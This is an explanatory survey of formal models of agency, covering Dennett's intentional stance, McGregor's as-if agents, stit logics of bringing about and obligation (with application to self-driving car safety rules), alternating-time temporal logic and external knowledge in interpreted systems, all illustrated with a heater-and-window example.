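# Formal models of agency that leave open whether machines are agents

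## What it means to model a system as an agent without claiming that it is one

A formal model of agency uses logic or mathematics to describe something as choosing, knowing, wanting or planning. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have developed many such models, and they apply them to robots and heating controls as readily as to people. This does not commit them to the view that a heating control is an agent in the sense that a person is. A modeller may describe a machine as wanting a warm room because that description predicts what the machine will do, without taking a position on anything else about the machine.

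In this section, the *system* is the thing under study, such as a thermostat, a robot or a language model. Calling it a system implies nothing about whether it is an agent. The *modeller* is the person or program that describes the system from outside.

The thermostat is the standard test case. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, so it qualifies. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske, however, held that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent but isn't one, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo recount in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025).

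*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) sets out Dretske's condition for action. A system's output is an action only if an internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce the output when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty, and learns to peck at red pellets selectively. The visual state that tracks red pellets now drives the pecking because it tracks them. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the cold and switches on the heating, but an engineer built in that connection and the thermostat did not learn it, so by Dretske's condition switching on the heating is not an action.

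The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to giving learning so much importance, since evolution or design could set up the same connection. One reply is that if evolution or design were enough, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it does assume the point in dispute. He thinks it might be better to require that an agent have some independence from what its designers knew, though he grants that more needs to be said.

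Language models have revived the dispute over what counts as an agent, because developers now give them memory and access to software tools and call the result an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science, which disagree about which systems qualify. Russell and Norvig's includes a thermostat, but a 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes it by requiring that a system consistently further goals over a long period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves require complex goal-directed action with limited outside control, but not mental states like a person's. They note that a robot can cross a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble ours.

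Philosophy has no settled definition of agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception ties action to intention, and the standard theory explains intention in terms of the agent's mental states causing what it does. Yet some beings that cannot act intentionally still seem to be genuine agents. Barreto, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call it notoriously difficult to determine whether a system has agency, and cite Dennett's puzzle about what principle could sort a rock, a thermostat and a robot. McGregor and colleagues work around the question. They argue that it is worth having a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, even if the sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important.

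### Dennett's three stances

Much of this work starts from Dennett's idea that there are different strategies for predicting the same object. He calls them stances.

In the *physical stance*, one predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what one knows about its physical makeup. Dennett calls this "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences". In the *design stance*, one skips the physics and assumes the thing will do what its maker meant it to do. Anyone can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires.

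*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples to show when it is more useful to describe a system by its goals and when by its mechanism. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola rather than some other path. A thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, and either will do. The third example is a program that plays the board game Go, specifically the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead through possible moves. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of the network than a mechanical one, which would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

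The Go example is the most useful of the three because the network on its own is purely reactive, taking in a board position and returning a move. The intentional stance works without anyone having to find a plan or a wish inside the network. Successful prediction is therefore weak evidence about what is going on inside, so a person can use the stance and stay neutral about whether the system is an agent.

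### Weak and strong agency

Computer scientists arrived at a similar division from the engineering side. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguish two uses of the word. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents through some communication language;
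- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals as well as responding.

An ordinary background process on a computer can have all four properties. McGregor and colleagues list Wooldridge and Jennings among those who count thermostats as agents, but a plain thermostat should fail this definition if it is read literally, since it has no language for talking to other agents and hardly takes the initiative.

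In the strong sense, an agent has these properties and is also "conceptualised or implemented using concepts that are more usually applied to humans", such as belief, intention and obligation. A programmer who *implements* beliefs puts something in the machine, such as a database of sentences that the program consults, but a modeller can *conceptualise* a machine as having beliefs even if it contains nothing of the kind. A system can therefore be a strong agent on this definition purely because of how someone chooses to think about it.

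### As-if agents

Simon McGregor's 2017 definition makes the modeller's choice explicit. Let *R* be a formal theory of rationality, a rule that determines which decisions are rational given certain beliefs and aims. Let *C* be the cognitive parameters, the particular beliefs and aims used in the rule. A system *X* is an *as-if agent with respect to (R, C)* if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that *R* prescribes given *C*.

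For the thermostat, let *R* be "choose the action most likely to achieve the goal". Let *C* contain the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, the belief that the sensor is accurate, and the belief that the room warms when the heating is on and cools when it is off. *R* then prescribes heating below 20 degrees and switching off above it. The thermostat does this, so it is an as-if agent with respect to *R* and *C*.

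The claim is incomplete without the pair, because other pairs fit the thermostat just as well. Suppose *C* contains the goal of getting as far from 20 degrees as possible, along with the mistaken belief that heating cools the room and switching off warms it. *R* still prescribes heating at 18 degrees and switching off at 22. McGregor and colleagues accept that there is rarely only one way in which a system can reasonably be treated as an agent. They also stay agnostic about whether a "true" agent would have to meet further conditions.

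### Three ways of staying neutral

A logician can write formulas about agents without placing any conditions on their minds. The name in the formula may stand for a person, a committee or a valve, and what matters is whether its choice made a difference to the outcome. Marek Sergot's logic of unwitting agency, which covers bringing something about without intending it or being aware of it, works this way. The usual logic of knowledge also places no conditions on agents' minds, since "*i* knows that *p*" describes the information available to *i*. Wooldridge and Jennings count that logic's neutrality about the cognitive structure of agents as an advantage.

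A modeller who wants to predict or explain a system's behaviour can ascribe beliefs and goals to it from outside. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended this practice in a 1978 passage that Wooldridge and Jennings quote. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for things whose workings are known, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose workings are only partly known.

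Nearly anything can be described this way. Yoav Shoham gave the example of a light switch, which can be treated as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We flick the switch to tell it what we want. This description is consistent and fits everything the switch does. It is also unclear how much such descriptions explain. People who worry about dangerous AI often say that a system would act in novel and harmful ways because it is goal-directed. A commenter on the forum post *grokking the intentional stance* replies that if "goal-directed" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system well, someone still has to explain why the stance predicts it well.

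Shoham concluded that describing a light switch as an agent "does not buy us anything", since we already have a simpler mechanical description. Comparing descriptions in this way also lets a modeller use the word "agent" without a theory of what agents really are. Orseau and colleagues describe a system both as a "device", directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, by the function it optimises. They give the two descriptions equal probability beforehand and update the odds using the observed behaviour. The result is explicitly a subjective probability. A figure close to one would mean that the agent description accounts for the behaviour much better than the device descriptions the modeller thought to include, and a modeller with a different list might get another figure.

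### A heater, a window and four basic concepts

A small example can introduce the concepts that these models share. A room has two controllers. The heater controller sets the heater on or off, and the window controller sets the window open or shut. They act at the same time, once per step. The room is warm at the next step if the heater is on and the window is shut, and cold otherwise.

| Heater | Window | Room at the next step |
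|---|---|---|
| on | shut | warm |
| on | open | cold |
| off | shut | cold |
| off | open | cold |

Neither controller can warm the room alone, but either can keep it cold.

A **policy** is a rule giving the probability π(*a* | *h*) of each action *a* after each history *h* of inputs and actions. "Switch on whenever the last reading was cold" is a policy for the heater controller because it gives "on" probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others. A policy describes only behaviour, including behaviour in situations that never come up.

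A **utility** function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Orseau and colleagues give each history a utility *u* between 0 and 1. They define the value of a policy as the expected sum *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later utilities less weight. For the heater, one could set *u* = 1 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold. Nothing in the heater has to store these numbers, which may exist only in the modeller's notes.

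A **possible world** is one complete way things could be, given some body of information. Jaakko Hintikka introduced the idea into the logic of knowledge in 1962, and Wooldridge and Jennings explain it with a game of poker. A player could write every possible deal of the cards on its own slip of paper and throw away the slips that conflict with what she can see. The remaining slips are the worlds possible for her, and she knows whatever is true on all of them. If the heater controller registers only its own setting, then two worlds remain when the heater is on, one with the window shut and one with it open, so the controller does not know whether the room will be warm. Two worlds also remain when the heater is off, but the room will be cold in both, so in this technical sense the controller knows the room will be cold.

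A **POMDP**, or partially observable Markov decision process, combines actions, uncertainty and value in one model. It has a set of hidden states and a set of actions. It gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probability of each observation, and a reward for each step, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. The solver never sees the state directly and has to choose actions based on past observations, which can be summarized as a probability distribution over the states, usually called a belief.

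For the heater controller, suppose the hidden part of the state is the position of the window, and the controller observes only whether the room is warm. Suppose also that the window keeps its position at each step with probability 0.9. A warm room gives a reward of 1, running the heater subtracts 0.3, and γ = 0, so only the coming step counts. If *b* is the probability that the window is shut, switching the heater on has an expected reward of *b* − 0.3, compared with 0 for leaving it off. The controller should therefore switch the heater on whenever *b* is above 0.3.

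The controller starts at *b* = 0.5 with the heater on. If the room turns warm, the window must have been shut, so *b* rises to 0.9 and the heater should stay on. If the room stays cold, the window must have been open, so *b* drops to 0.1 and the heater should go off. With the heater off, the room is cold whether the window is open or shut, so the temperature gives no further information about the window. Because the window may have moved, *b* then rises at each step, to 0.18, 0.244, 0.295 and 0.336. After four steps off, *b* has passed 0.3 and the heater should come on again.

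A heating controller might wait four steps whenever the heater has run and the room has stayed cold, then try again. A modeller can describe the controller as believing that the window is probably open and waiting until it is less sure. An engineer could get exactly the same behaviour from a timer that uses no probabilities.

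## Bringing something about without intending it

The heater and window controllers in the previous section have no intentions, but an engineer who finds the room cold can still ask which of them made it cold. Logicians have developed a family of formal languages for questions like this, called *stit* logics. The name is short for "sees to it that", a phrase that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in the 1980s as a standard form for statements about what agents do. A stit formula means that an agent's choice guaranteed an outcome, regardless of why the agent made that choice.

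### Moments, histories and choices

A stit model is a tree of *moments*. The tree branches only towards the future, so each moment has a single past and may have many futures. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. A formula has a truth value at a moment on a history, because "the room will be warm" can be true at a moment on one history and false at the same moment on another.

The two controllers need only one moment, *m*, with four histories running through it:

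- *h*₁: heater on, window shut, room warm at the next step
- *h*₂: heater on, window open, room cold
- *h*₃: heater off, window shut, room cold
- *h*₄: heater off, window open, room cold

In the model, an action is the set of histories it leaves open. The heater controller chooses between on ({*h*₁, *h*₂}) and off ({*h*₃, *h*₄}). The window controller chooses between shut ({*h*₁, *h*₃}) and open ({*h*₂, *h*₄}).

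In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) adopt three conditions on choices from the philosopher John Horty. First, an agent's choices at a moment form a partition, meaning that every history through the moment belongs to exactly one of them. Second, agents are independent, meaning that whatever each of them chooses at a moment, at least one history belongs to all their choices. For example, "on" and "open" share *h*₂, so neither controller can take away the other's options. Third, if two histories diverge only after *m*, they belong to the same choice at *m*, so a controller can't choose between them yet.

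### Two ways of seeing to it

The simpler stit operator is named after the logician Brian Chellas. |*A*| is the set of histories through *m* on which *A* is true. An agent sees to it that *A*, in the Chellas sense, if its choice on the actual history lies wholly inside |*A*|, which means that *A* is true whatever else happens.

The *deliberative* operator also requires *A* to be false on at least one history through *m*, so *A* was not inevitable at *m*. Despite its name, the operator does not require the agent to deliberate.

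Suppose the heater stays off. The room is cold on both histories in the heater's choice, so in the Chellas sense the heater sees to it that the room is cold. It also does so in the deliberative sense, because the room is warm on *h*₁. Now suppose the heater is on, the window is shut and the room turns warm. The heater's choice also contains *h*₂, on which the room is cold, so the heater does not see to it that the room is warm. Neither does the window, because its choice contains *h*₃, on which the room is also cold. The two choices together leave only *h*₁, so the heater and the window jointly see to it that the room is warm.

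The Chellas operator follows the same laws as the standard logic of knowledge, with "every history in the agent's choice" in place of "every world compatible with the agent's information". If an agent sees to it that *A*, then *A* is true, and the agent also sees to everything that *A* implies. Awkwardly, every agent also sees to whatever was going to happen anyway. For example, if the moon rises on all four histories, the heater sees to it that the moon rises.

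The deliberative operator avoids that result, but it does not obey the law about implications. A heater that is off sees to it that the room is cold, but it does not see to it that the room is either cold or warm, because nothing could have prevented that. Two laws still hold: what an agent sees to is true, and an agent that sees to *A* and to *B* sees to both together.

An agent refrains from *A* if it deliberatively sees to it that it does not deliberatively see to *A*. By switching on, the heater refrains from making the room cold, even if the room ends up cold because the window is open. Horty showed that refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it.

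Independence rules out one kind of delegation. Neither controller can see to it, in the deliberative sense, that the other sees to something at the same moment. Suppose the heater's choice guaranteed that the window controller would guarantee *A* at that moment. Take any history through *m*. The window controller's choice on that history overlaps with the heater's choice, and where they overlap, the window controller's choice guarantees *A*. So *A* is true throughout the window controller's choice, including on the history we started from. The same holds for every history through *m*, so nothing could have prevented *A*, and the window controller did not see to it in the deliberative sense.

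### Sergot's unwitting agents

*The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot, 2008) makes no assumptions about what agents can perceive or work out. They may be people, computer programs that deliberate, or simple devices that only react. In the main example, two agents are at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If one end goes up and the other does not, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks. An agent can help break the vase even if it can't detect a vase and doesn't know the other agent exists.

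He left minds out because many computer systems consist of simple interacting parts that cannot reason. He also wanted to see how much one can say about joint action before adding intention or communication.

Sergot's formulas describe *transitions*, single steps from one state to the next. Each transition has a label recording what happens in it, and a function picks out each agent's part of the label. Three operators then compare a transition with the alternatives from the same starting state:

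- [alt]φ is true if φ holds in every alternative.
- [*x*]φ is true if φ holds in every alternative in which *x* does the same thing.
- [−*x*]φ is true if φ holds in every alternative in which all the agents other than *x* do the same thing.

From these Sergot defines two senses of "*x* brings it about that φ":

E*ₓ*φ = [*x*]φ and not [alt]φ

E⁺*ₓ*φ = [*x*]φ and not [−*x*]φ

Under both definitions, what *x* did was enough for φ. E also requires that φ could have failed, and E⁺ requires that φ could have failed even if all the other agents had acted as they did. Since φ holds in every alternative where *x* acts the same, any alternative without φ must be one where *x* acts differently. Neither definition therefore needs a separate condition about what would have happened had *x* acted differently.

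Here is how the definitions apply to the heating example:

| Heater | Window | Room | Brings about the result (E) | Brings it about alone (E⁺) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | shut | warm | neither controller | neither controller |
| on | open | cold | window | window |
| off | shut | cold | heater | heater |
| off | open | cold | heater and window | neither controller |

In the last row, each controller did enough to make the room cold, so the room would still have been cold without the other's contribution. In Sergot's parallel case, two blind robots push against the same spring-loaded door, and each is strong enough to keep it shut. Both bring it about that the door stays shut, but neither does so alone.

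The formulas describe steps, so they can distinguish starting something from keeping it going. When the heater is off, it brings about a change if a warm room turns cold as a result, and it *sustains* the cold if the room was already cold.

Sergot's models also drop the independence condition. Suppose a lock holds the window shut whenever the heater is on. The heater can then never be on while the window is open, a restriction that ordinary stit forbids. In Sergot's logic, a heater that is on brings it about that the window controller brings it about that the window is shut, so the heater also brings it about that the window is shut. Some logicians object to this inference, but Sergot thinks it is unproblematic when the agency is unwitting.

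He developed the logic partly for systems in which many programs act independently under rules. Suppose the rules mark each step as compliant or non-compliant for agent *x*, and the mark depends only on the starting state and what *x* does. A violation can then happen either because the other agents' actions left *x* no way to comply, or because *x* failed to comply when it could have done so with the other agents' actions unchanged. The second kind is E⁺*ₓ* applied to *x*'s own violation.

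Sergot's E resembles an operator in the Finnish philosopher Ingmar Pörn's 1977 logic of action. Both require that what the agent did was enough to bring about the outcome, and that the outcome might have been otherwise. But Pörn compares whole situations, asking whether an agent does at least as much in one as in another, or none of the same things. Sergot finds these comparisons obscure. For example, a robot that lifts its end of the table and otherwise behaves as before presumably does at least as much as one that leaves it down, but the consequences are quite different. Sergot instead asks only whether the agent does the same thing in both situations.

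The relation "does the same thing" divides the alternatives into sets that do not overlap, so Sergot can reuse the known axioms for what a group of people would know if they pooled their information. Pörn's comparisons do not produce such a division. Pörn's logic also applies to states of affairs rather than steps and has no counterpart to E⁺.

### When several agents do it together

Suppose one agent lifts its end of the table, the other leaves its end down, and the vase falls. The two actions together were enough to make the vase fall, but neither was enough on its own, since the table would have stayed level if the other agent had done the same.

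The obvious definition says that a group brings about φ if its members' actions were jointly enough for φ and φ could have failed. This lets in too many groups. If the two agents at the table pass the test, so do the same two plus a third agent standing in the corner. Sergot works through several repairs and recommends two of them, which he writes with Greek letters:

- **Δ**: the group's actions were enough, no smaller part of the group would have been enough, and φ could have failed.
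- **Γ**: the group's actions were enough, and for each member, φ could have failed if that member alone had acted differently.

Both definitions exclude the agent in the corner. Γ is stricter, and at most one group can satisfy it, whereas several can satisfy Δ at once. Suppose three robots push the spring-loaded door and any two can hold it shut. Each of the three pairs satisfies Δ, but no group satisfies Γ, because the door stays shut whichever robot lets go.

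Sergot also tried requiring that the group be minimal and that φ could have failed even if everyone outside the group had acted the same way. With three robots at the door, every pair meets these conditions. With four, no pair does, because the other two would still have held the door. He calls this very odd, and it is hard to see why adding a fourth robot should change the result.

In the heating example, the pair satisfies Γ when the room is warm. When the heater is off and the window is open, each controller satisfies Δ by itself and nothing satisfies Γ, so the engineer can't single out one device as responsible for the cold. Dividing the responsibility is a separate problem, for which other authors have proposed degrees of responsibility.

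All these definitions are demanding because they require an action to guarantee the outcome. If a tilted table only sometimes makes the vase fall, nobody's action guarantees the fall, so no one brings it about in any of these senses, even when the vase does fall. Sergot accepts that a weaker sense of bringing something about deserves attention.

### Does a deterministic program have a choice?

Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu's 2001 book on stit is subtitled *Agents and Choices in Our Indeterminist World*. Computer programs often look like poor candidates for an indeterminist theory of agency because they follow fixed rules. If a heater's program follows the rule "stay off if the last reading was above 20 degrees", and the last reading was 21, the program won't switch the heater on.

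A modeller could give the heater only the choice that its program allows, which then contains every history through the moment. In the Chellas sense, the heater then sees to whatever was going to happen anyway, and in the deliberative sense it never sees to anything. If the modeller instead gives the heater both "on" and "off", the model contains histories that the program would never produce, and it seems to give the heater a freedom it does not have. So stit is either uninformative about deterministic programs or relies on an unstated assumption of free choice.

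The best reply is that the alternatives belong to the model's level of description. The heating model lists the settings the hardware accepts and what happens to the room under each combination. Because it leaves out the program and the last reading, both settings are possible in the model. "The heater saw to it that the room was cold" then means that being off was enough for a cold room and that some other combination of settings would have made the room warm. Neither claim is about the program's freedom, and an engineer could check both by working the switches by hand.

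This reply fits how people use these logics. Sergot allows agents that follow fixed rules, and notes that an agent need not have freely chosen its part in a transition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply stit to the part of a self-driving car that decides to change lanes or turn right, and leave out the equations that govern the car's motion.

The reply answers the charge of smuggling, but it makes stit claims relative to a model. If the modeller adds the program and the last reading to the description, the heater has no alternatives left, so it sees to nothing, even though it saw to it that the room was cold in the original model. If the model extends back to the day an engineer chose the threshold, the engineer may be the one who saw to it. A stit claim therefore needs a stated level of description, just as McGregor's as-if claims need stated beliefs and aims.

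Even so, the modeller must choose alternatives that are settings the device really accepts, and give each setting the result it would really have. If someone has cut the heater's power cable, the room will be cold whatever the controller does, so in a correct model the heater no longer deliberatively sees to it.

Anyone who uses stit to analyse free will cannot give this reply, because they need the alternatives to be open to the agent itself. The reply also weakens claims such as that a deterministic program "could have complied" with a rule, which now means only that a different output would have complied. Such a claim probably criticises the programmer, if it criticises anyone.

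### What a machine ought to do

Horty extended stit to say what an agent ought to do by assigning each history a utility. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents choose, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. Under the *dominance ought*, an agent ought to see to it that *A* if every one of its optimal actions guarantees *A*.

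Suppose a warm room is worth 1 and a cold room 0. If the window is shut, switching the heater on gives 1 and leaving it off gives 0. If the window is open, both give 0. Switching on therefore dominates leaving it off, so the heater ought to see to it that it is on. But the heater cannot guarantee that the room is warm, so it does not follow that it ought to see to that. The two controllers can guarantee a warm room together, and as a group they ought to do so.

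If running the heater subtracts 0.3, as in the POMDP of the previous section, "on" gives 0.7 with the window shut and −0.3 with it open, while "off" gives 0 in both cases. Neither action dominates, so both are optimal and the heater has no obligation to switch on. Because the dominance ought does not use probabilities, this holds however likely it is that the window is shut. The POMDP controller would switch on whenever that probability was above 0.3.

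What the heater ought to do follows from numbers that the modeller assigned to the histories, and the heater doesn't have to recognise the obligation. Its obligations also include side effects. If a fan whirs whenever the heater is on, a heater that ought to be on also ought to see to it that the fan whirs.

### Checking the obligations of self-driving cars

Engineers normally specify a car's behaviour in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that temporal logic is unsuitable for expressing obligations. If something is necessarily true then it is true, but a car may fail to do what it ought to do, and engineers then want to know what it should do next.

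In one example, a car can stay behind a slower car or move into the oncoming lane to overtake it. The histories in which it stays are worth more, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the histories in which it then returns to its lane are worth more than those in which it carries on towards a collision, so it ought to return. This second obligation follows from the same model, without a separate rule for cars that have broken the first.

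They applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that is meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. They formalised four of the six rules and left out two as too vague. Their first version of the rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" obliged a car that was skidding through a junction and couldn't stop to make every other car give way to it. In the revised version, a car must not proceed unless it has been given right of way, and the group must give right of way to someone.

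Shea-Blymyer and Abbas revised the rule about changing lanes more heavily. In 2020 they wrote it as an *obligation* to refrain from waiting for a perfect gap. The journal version, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), made it a *permission* not to wait. A cautious car that waits unnecessarily breaks the first rule but not the second.

Mobileye's rules treat accidents between two other cars as outside a car's responsibility. In their most striking criticism, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read this as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such accidents. By Horty's equivalence, that amounts to allowing the car to facilitate them.

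The logic is valid, but the formula for "facilitate" requires the car to *guarantee* the accident. In one everyday example, a driver brakes repeatedly, the car behind brakes too, and a third car runs into it. If the third driver could have stopped in time, the independence condition implies that the first driver's choice did not guarantee the crash. Describing this case requires the weaker sense of bringing about that Sergot mentions, in which an action makes an outcome possible without making it certain. The worry about Mobileye's rules may well be right, but this proof doesn't establish it for the example.

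To check obligations by computer, they describe a controller as a *stit automaton*. The automaton has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to others, a weight on each transition, and a rule for combining the weights along an infinite run into one value. The weights might be times to collision, and the value of a run the shortest time in it. Running the automaton in every possible way produces a stit tree.

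For each action available at the start, the checking algorithm finds the best and worst values of the runs that begin with that action. It discards an action if some other action's worst value is higher than the discarded action's best. It then uses an ordinary temporal-logic checker to test whether every run from each remaining action satisfies the formula *A*. If so, the controller has an obligation to see to it that *A*.

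Checking an unconditional obligation takes O(2σ(|*T*| + *c* + |*T*|·2^|φ|)) time, where |*T*| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, *c* is the time needed to find the best and worst values, and |φ| is the length of the temporal formula. The time spent checking the formula grows linearly with the size of the controller but exponentially with the length of the formula, so short rules are practical to check even for large controllers. Conditional obligations take longer, by a factor that includes σ^τ, where τ is the number of steps it takes to settle whether the condition holds. With three transitions out of each state and ten steps, σ^τ is 59,049.

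Comparing best and worst values suits a single agent facing chance, but it can miss obligations when there are other agents. Suppose in the heating example that turning the heater on is worth 3 if the window is shut and 1 if it is open, while leaving it off is worth 2 and 0 respectively. If the window controller is an agent, "on" is better whether the window is shut or open, so the heater ought to be on. If the modeller instead treats the window as chance inside the heater's automaton, the values for "on" run from 1 to 3 and those for "off" from 0 to 2. Because these ranges overlap, the algorithm keeps both actions, and the heater is no longer obliged to be on. Calling the window controller an agent can therefore change what the heater ought to do, even though it implies nothing about the controller's mind.

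Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm in Python and used it to check a highway-driving controller, adapted from earlier research, for obligations and permissions related to Mobileye's rules. They point out that having an obligation is different from meeting it. A positive result means the controller's values favour the required behaviour, but the car might still behave otherwise.

Other researchers have extended stit in ways that matter for AI systems. Lyon and van Berkel have developed automated proof methods for stit logics of obligation, which can help check whether an autonomous system complies with its duties. Jan Broersen has added knowledge to stit and used the resulting logic to distinguish the states of mind that criminal law calls mens rea. Computability limits how far such extensions can go, because many of the more expressive stit logics for groups are undecidable,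 meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is satisfiable.

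## What a system can achieve and what it can be said to know

A stit formula describes the choice an agent made. An engineer who is still designing a heating system wants to know what the heater could guarantee if somebody programmed it well. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduces a logic for such questions, usually called ATL. It was designed for *open systems*, whose behaviour depends partly on what their surroundings do.

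Older temporal logics could state that something happens on every possible course of events, or on at least one, but this is not always enough to describe open systems. Engineers checking the memory protocol of the Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer, wanted to be sure that no processor could get permanently locked out of a memory cell. Their formula required only that each processor could always get access eventually if all the processors cooperated. ATL can express the stronger requirement that a processor can get access whatever the others do.

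### Players, moves and coalitions

ATL formulas describe a *concurrent game structure*, which consists of:

- a number *k* of players;
- a finite set of states, with a list of the basic statements that are true in each;
- for each player *a* and state *q*, a number *dₐ*(*q*) ≥ 1 of available moves;
- a transition function δ, where δ(*q*, *j*₁, …, *jₖ*) is the next state if player 1 makes move *j*₁, player 2 makes move *j*₂, and so on.

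In the heating example, the players are the heater and the window, the states are warm and cold, and each player has two moves in each state. As before, the moves lead to a warm room only if the heater's is "on" and the window's is "shut".

A *strategy* for a player is a function that picks one of the player's available moves after every finite sequence of states. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩γ is true at a state if the players in the group *A* have strategies that make γ true whatever the other players do. Here γ is a statement about the future, written with X for "at the next step", G for "always" and F for "eventually". Only the first move of each strategy matters for X, so ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X φ is true if the players in *A* have moves that make φ true at the next step, whatever moves the other players make.

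| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨heater⟩⟩X cold | true | "off" leads to a cold room whether the window is open or shut |
| ⟨⟨heater⟩⟩X warm | false | "on" fails if the window is open, and "off" always fails |
| ⟨⟨heater, window⟩⟩X warm | true | "on" and "shut" together lead to a warm room |

The older logics are the two extreme cases. If *A* is empty, ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩γ means that γ holds on every course of events. If *A* contains all the players, the formula means that γ holds on at least one.

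In this logic, a player is anything that has at least one move in every state. Alur and colleagues use players to represent a train, the controller of a crossing gate, a scheduler that decides which process runs next, and the environment as a whole. A strategy is a mathematical function, which the player need not store or compute.

If a formula is true, a suitable strategy exists, but the device may not follow it. A heater programmed to stay on all day can still force a cold room in this sense, because the model gives it the move "off". The formula is best read as a claim about the programs an engineer could install. Alur and colleagues use it that way when they treat controller design as checking a formula. For example, ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe is true if some way of controlling the system keeps it safe forever.

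What a player can achieve also depends on when it moves. Suppose each state records whether the heater is on and whether the window is open, and the window controller gains a move that shuts the window if the heater is being set to on in the same step and opens it otherwise. No new sequence of states becomes possible, since the window could already end up in either position. But the window controller can now guarantee that the window is shut exactly when the heater is on. So a complete list of what the system might do doesn't determine what each part of it can bring about. Alur and colleagues make this point with two processes that each set a variable.

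### Knowledge ascribed by the designer

All the players so far can see the whole state. Real controllers see only part of it, so a designer needs an account of what a component knows. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) described the prevailing view at the time, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing it or could derive one from those it stores. He contrasted this with an approach he called *situated automata*, which defines knowledge by how the machine's states relate to the states of its environment.

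Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, gave the second idea a general definition. A *global state* consists of the state of the environment and the *local state* of each component. A *run* is one complete way the global state could develop over time, and a system is a set of runs. A component knows φ in a global state if φ is true in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state. An *interpreted system* is a set of runs with a rule that specifies which basic statements are true in each global state. The standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues 1995), uses this framework.

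A heater controller's local state might be a single bit that shows whether the room is warm. If the room starts cold and the bit later shows "warm", the heater must have been on and the window shut during the last step, because nothing else warms the room. The controller can therefore be said to know that the window was shut, although nothing in it refers to a window.

Now suppose sunlight can also warm the room. The system then includes runs in which the room is warm and the window was open, so the controller no longer knows that the window was shut. The controller itself is the same, but its knowledge changed because the modeller added runs. A modeller who forgot about the sun would wrongly conclude that the controller knows the window was shut.

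Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge *external*. The designer uses it to reason about the system, but a component can't answer questions on the basis of it. The lecture notes *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* likewise do not assume that agents compute what they know. Experiments that look for beliefs inside language models test for something more demanding.

Sergot's *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic* (2008) describes a complaint about possible-worlds models, that it is often unclear how the worlds relate to the states of an actual computer. The definition also answers this complaint, because the worlds in an interpreted system are its global states.

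In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) used external knowledge to build machines. The designer writes down in logic what the machine should know, then compiles this specification into a digital machine that satisfies it. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, the finished machine works within a provable time limit and contains no symbolic expressions.

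### What follows from the definition, and what depends on the system

External knowledge obeys the standard logic S5. Whatever a component knows is true, and the component knows what it knows and what it doesn't know. When the one-bit controller shows "cold", for example, it knows that it does not know whether the window was open. This means only that the controller lacks that information in every global state where the bit shows "cold", and it does not require self-reflection.

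Fagin and colleagues found that S5 is sometimes too permissive, because it allows states of knowledge that a particular system can never reach. Their example has two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact *p* about the environment. Alice doesn't know whether *p* is true, but she is sure that if *p* is true, Bob knows it, and that if *p* is false, he hasn't found that out.

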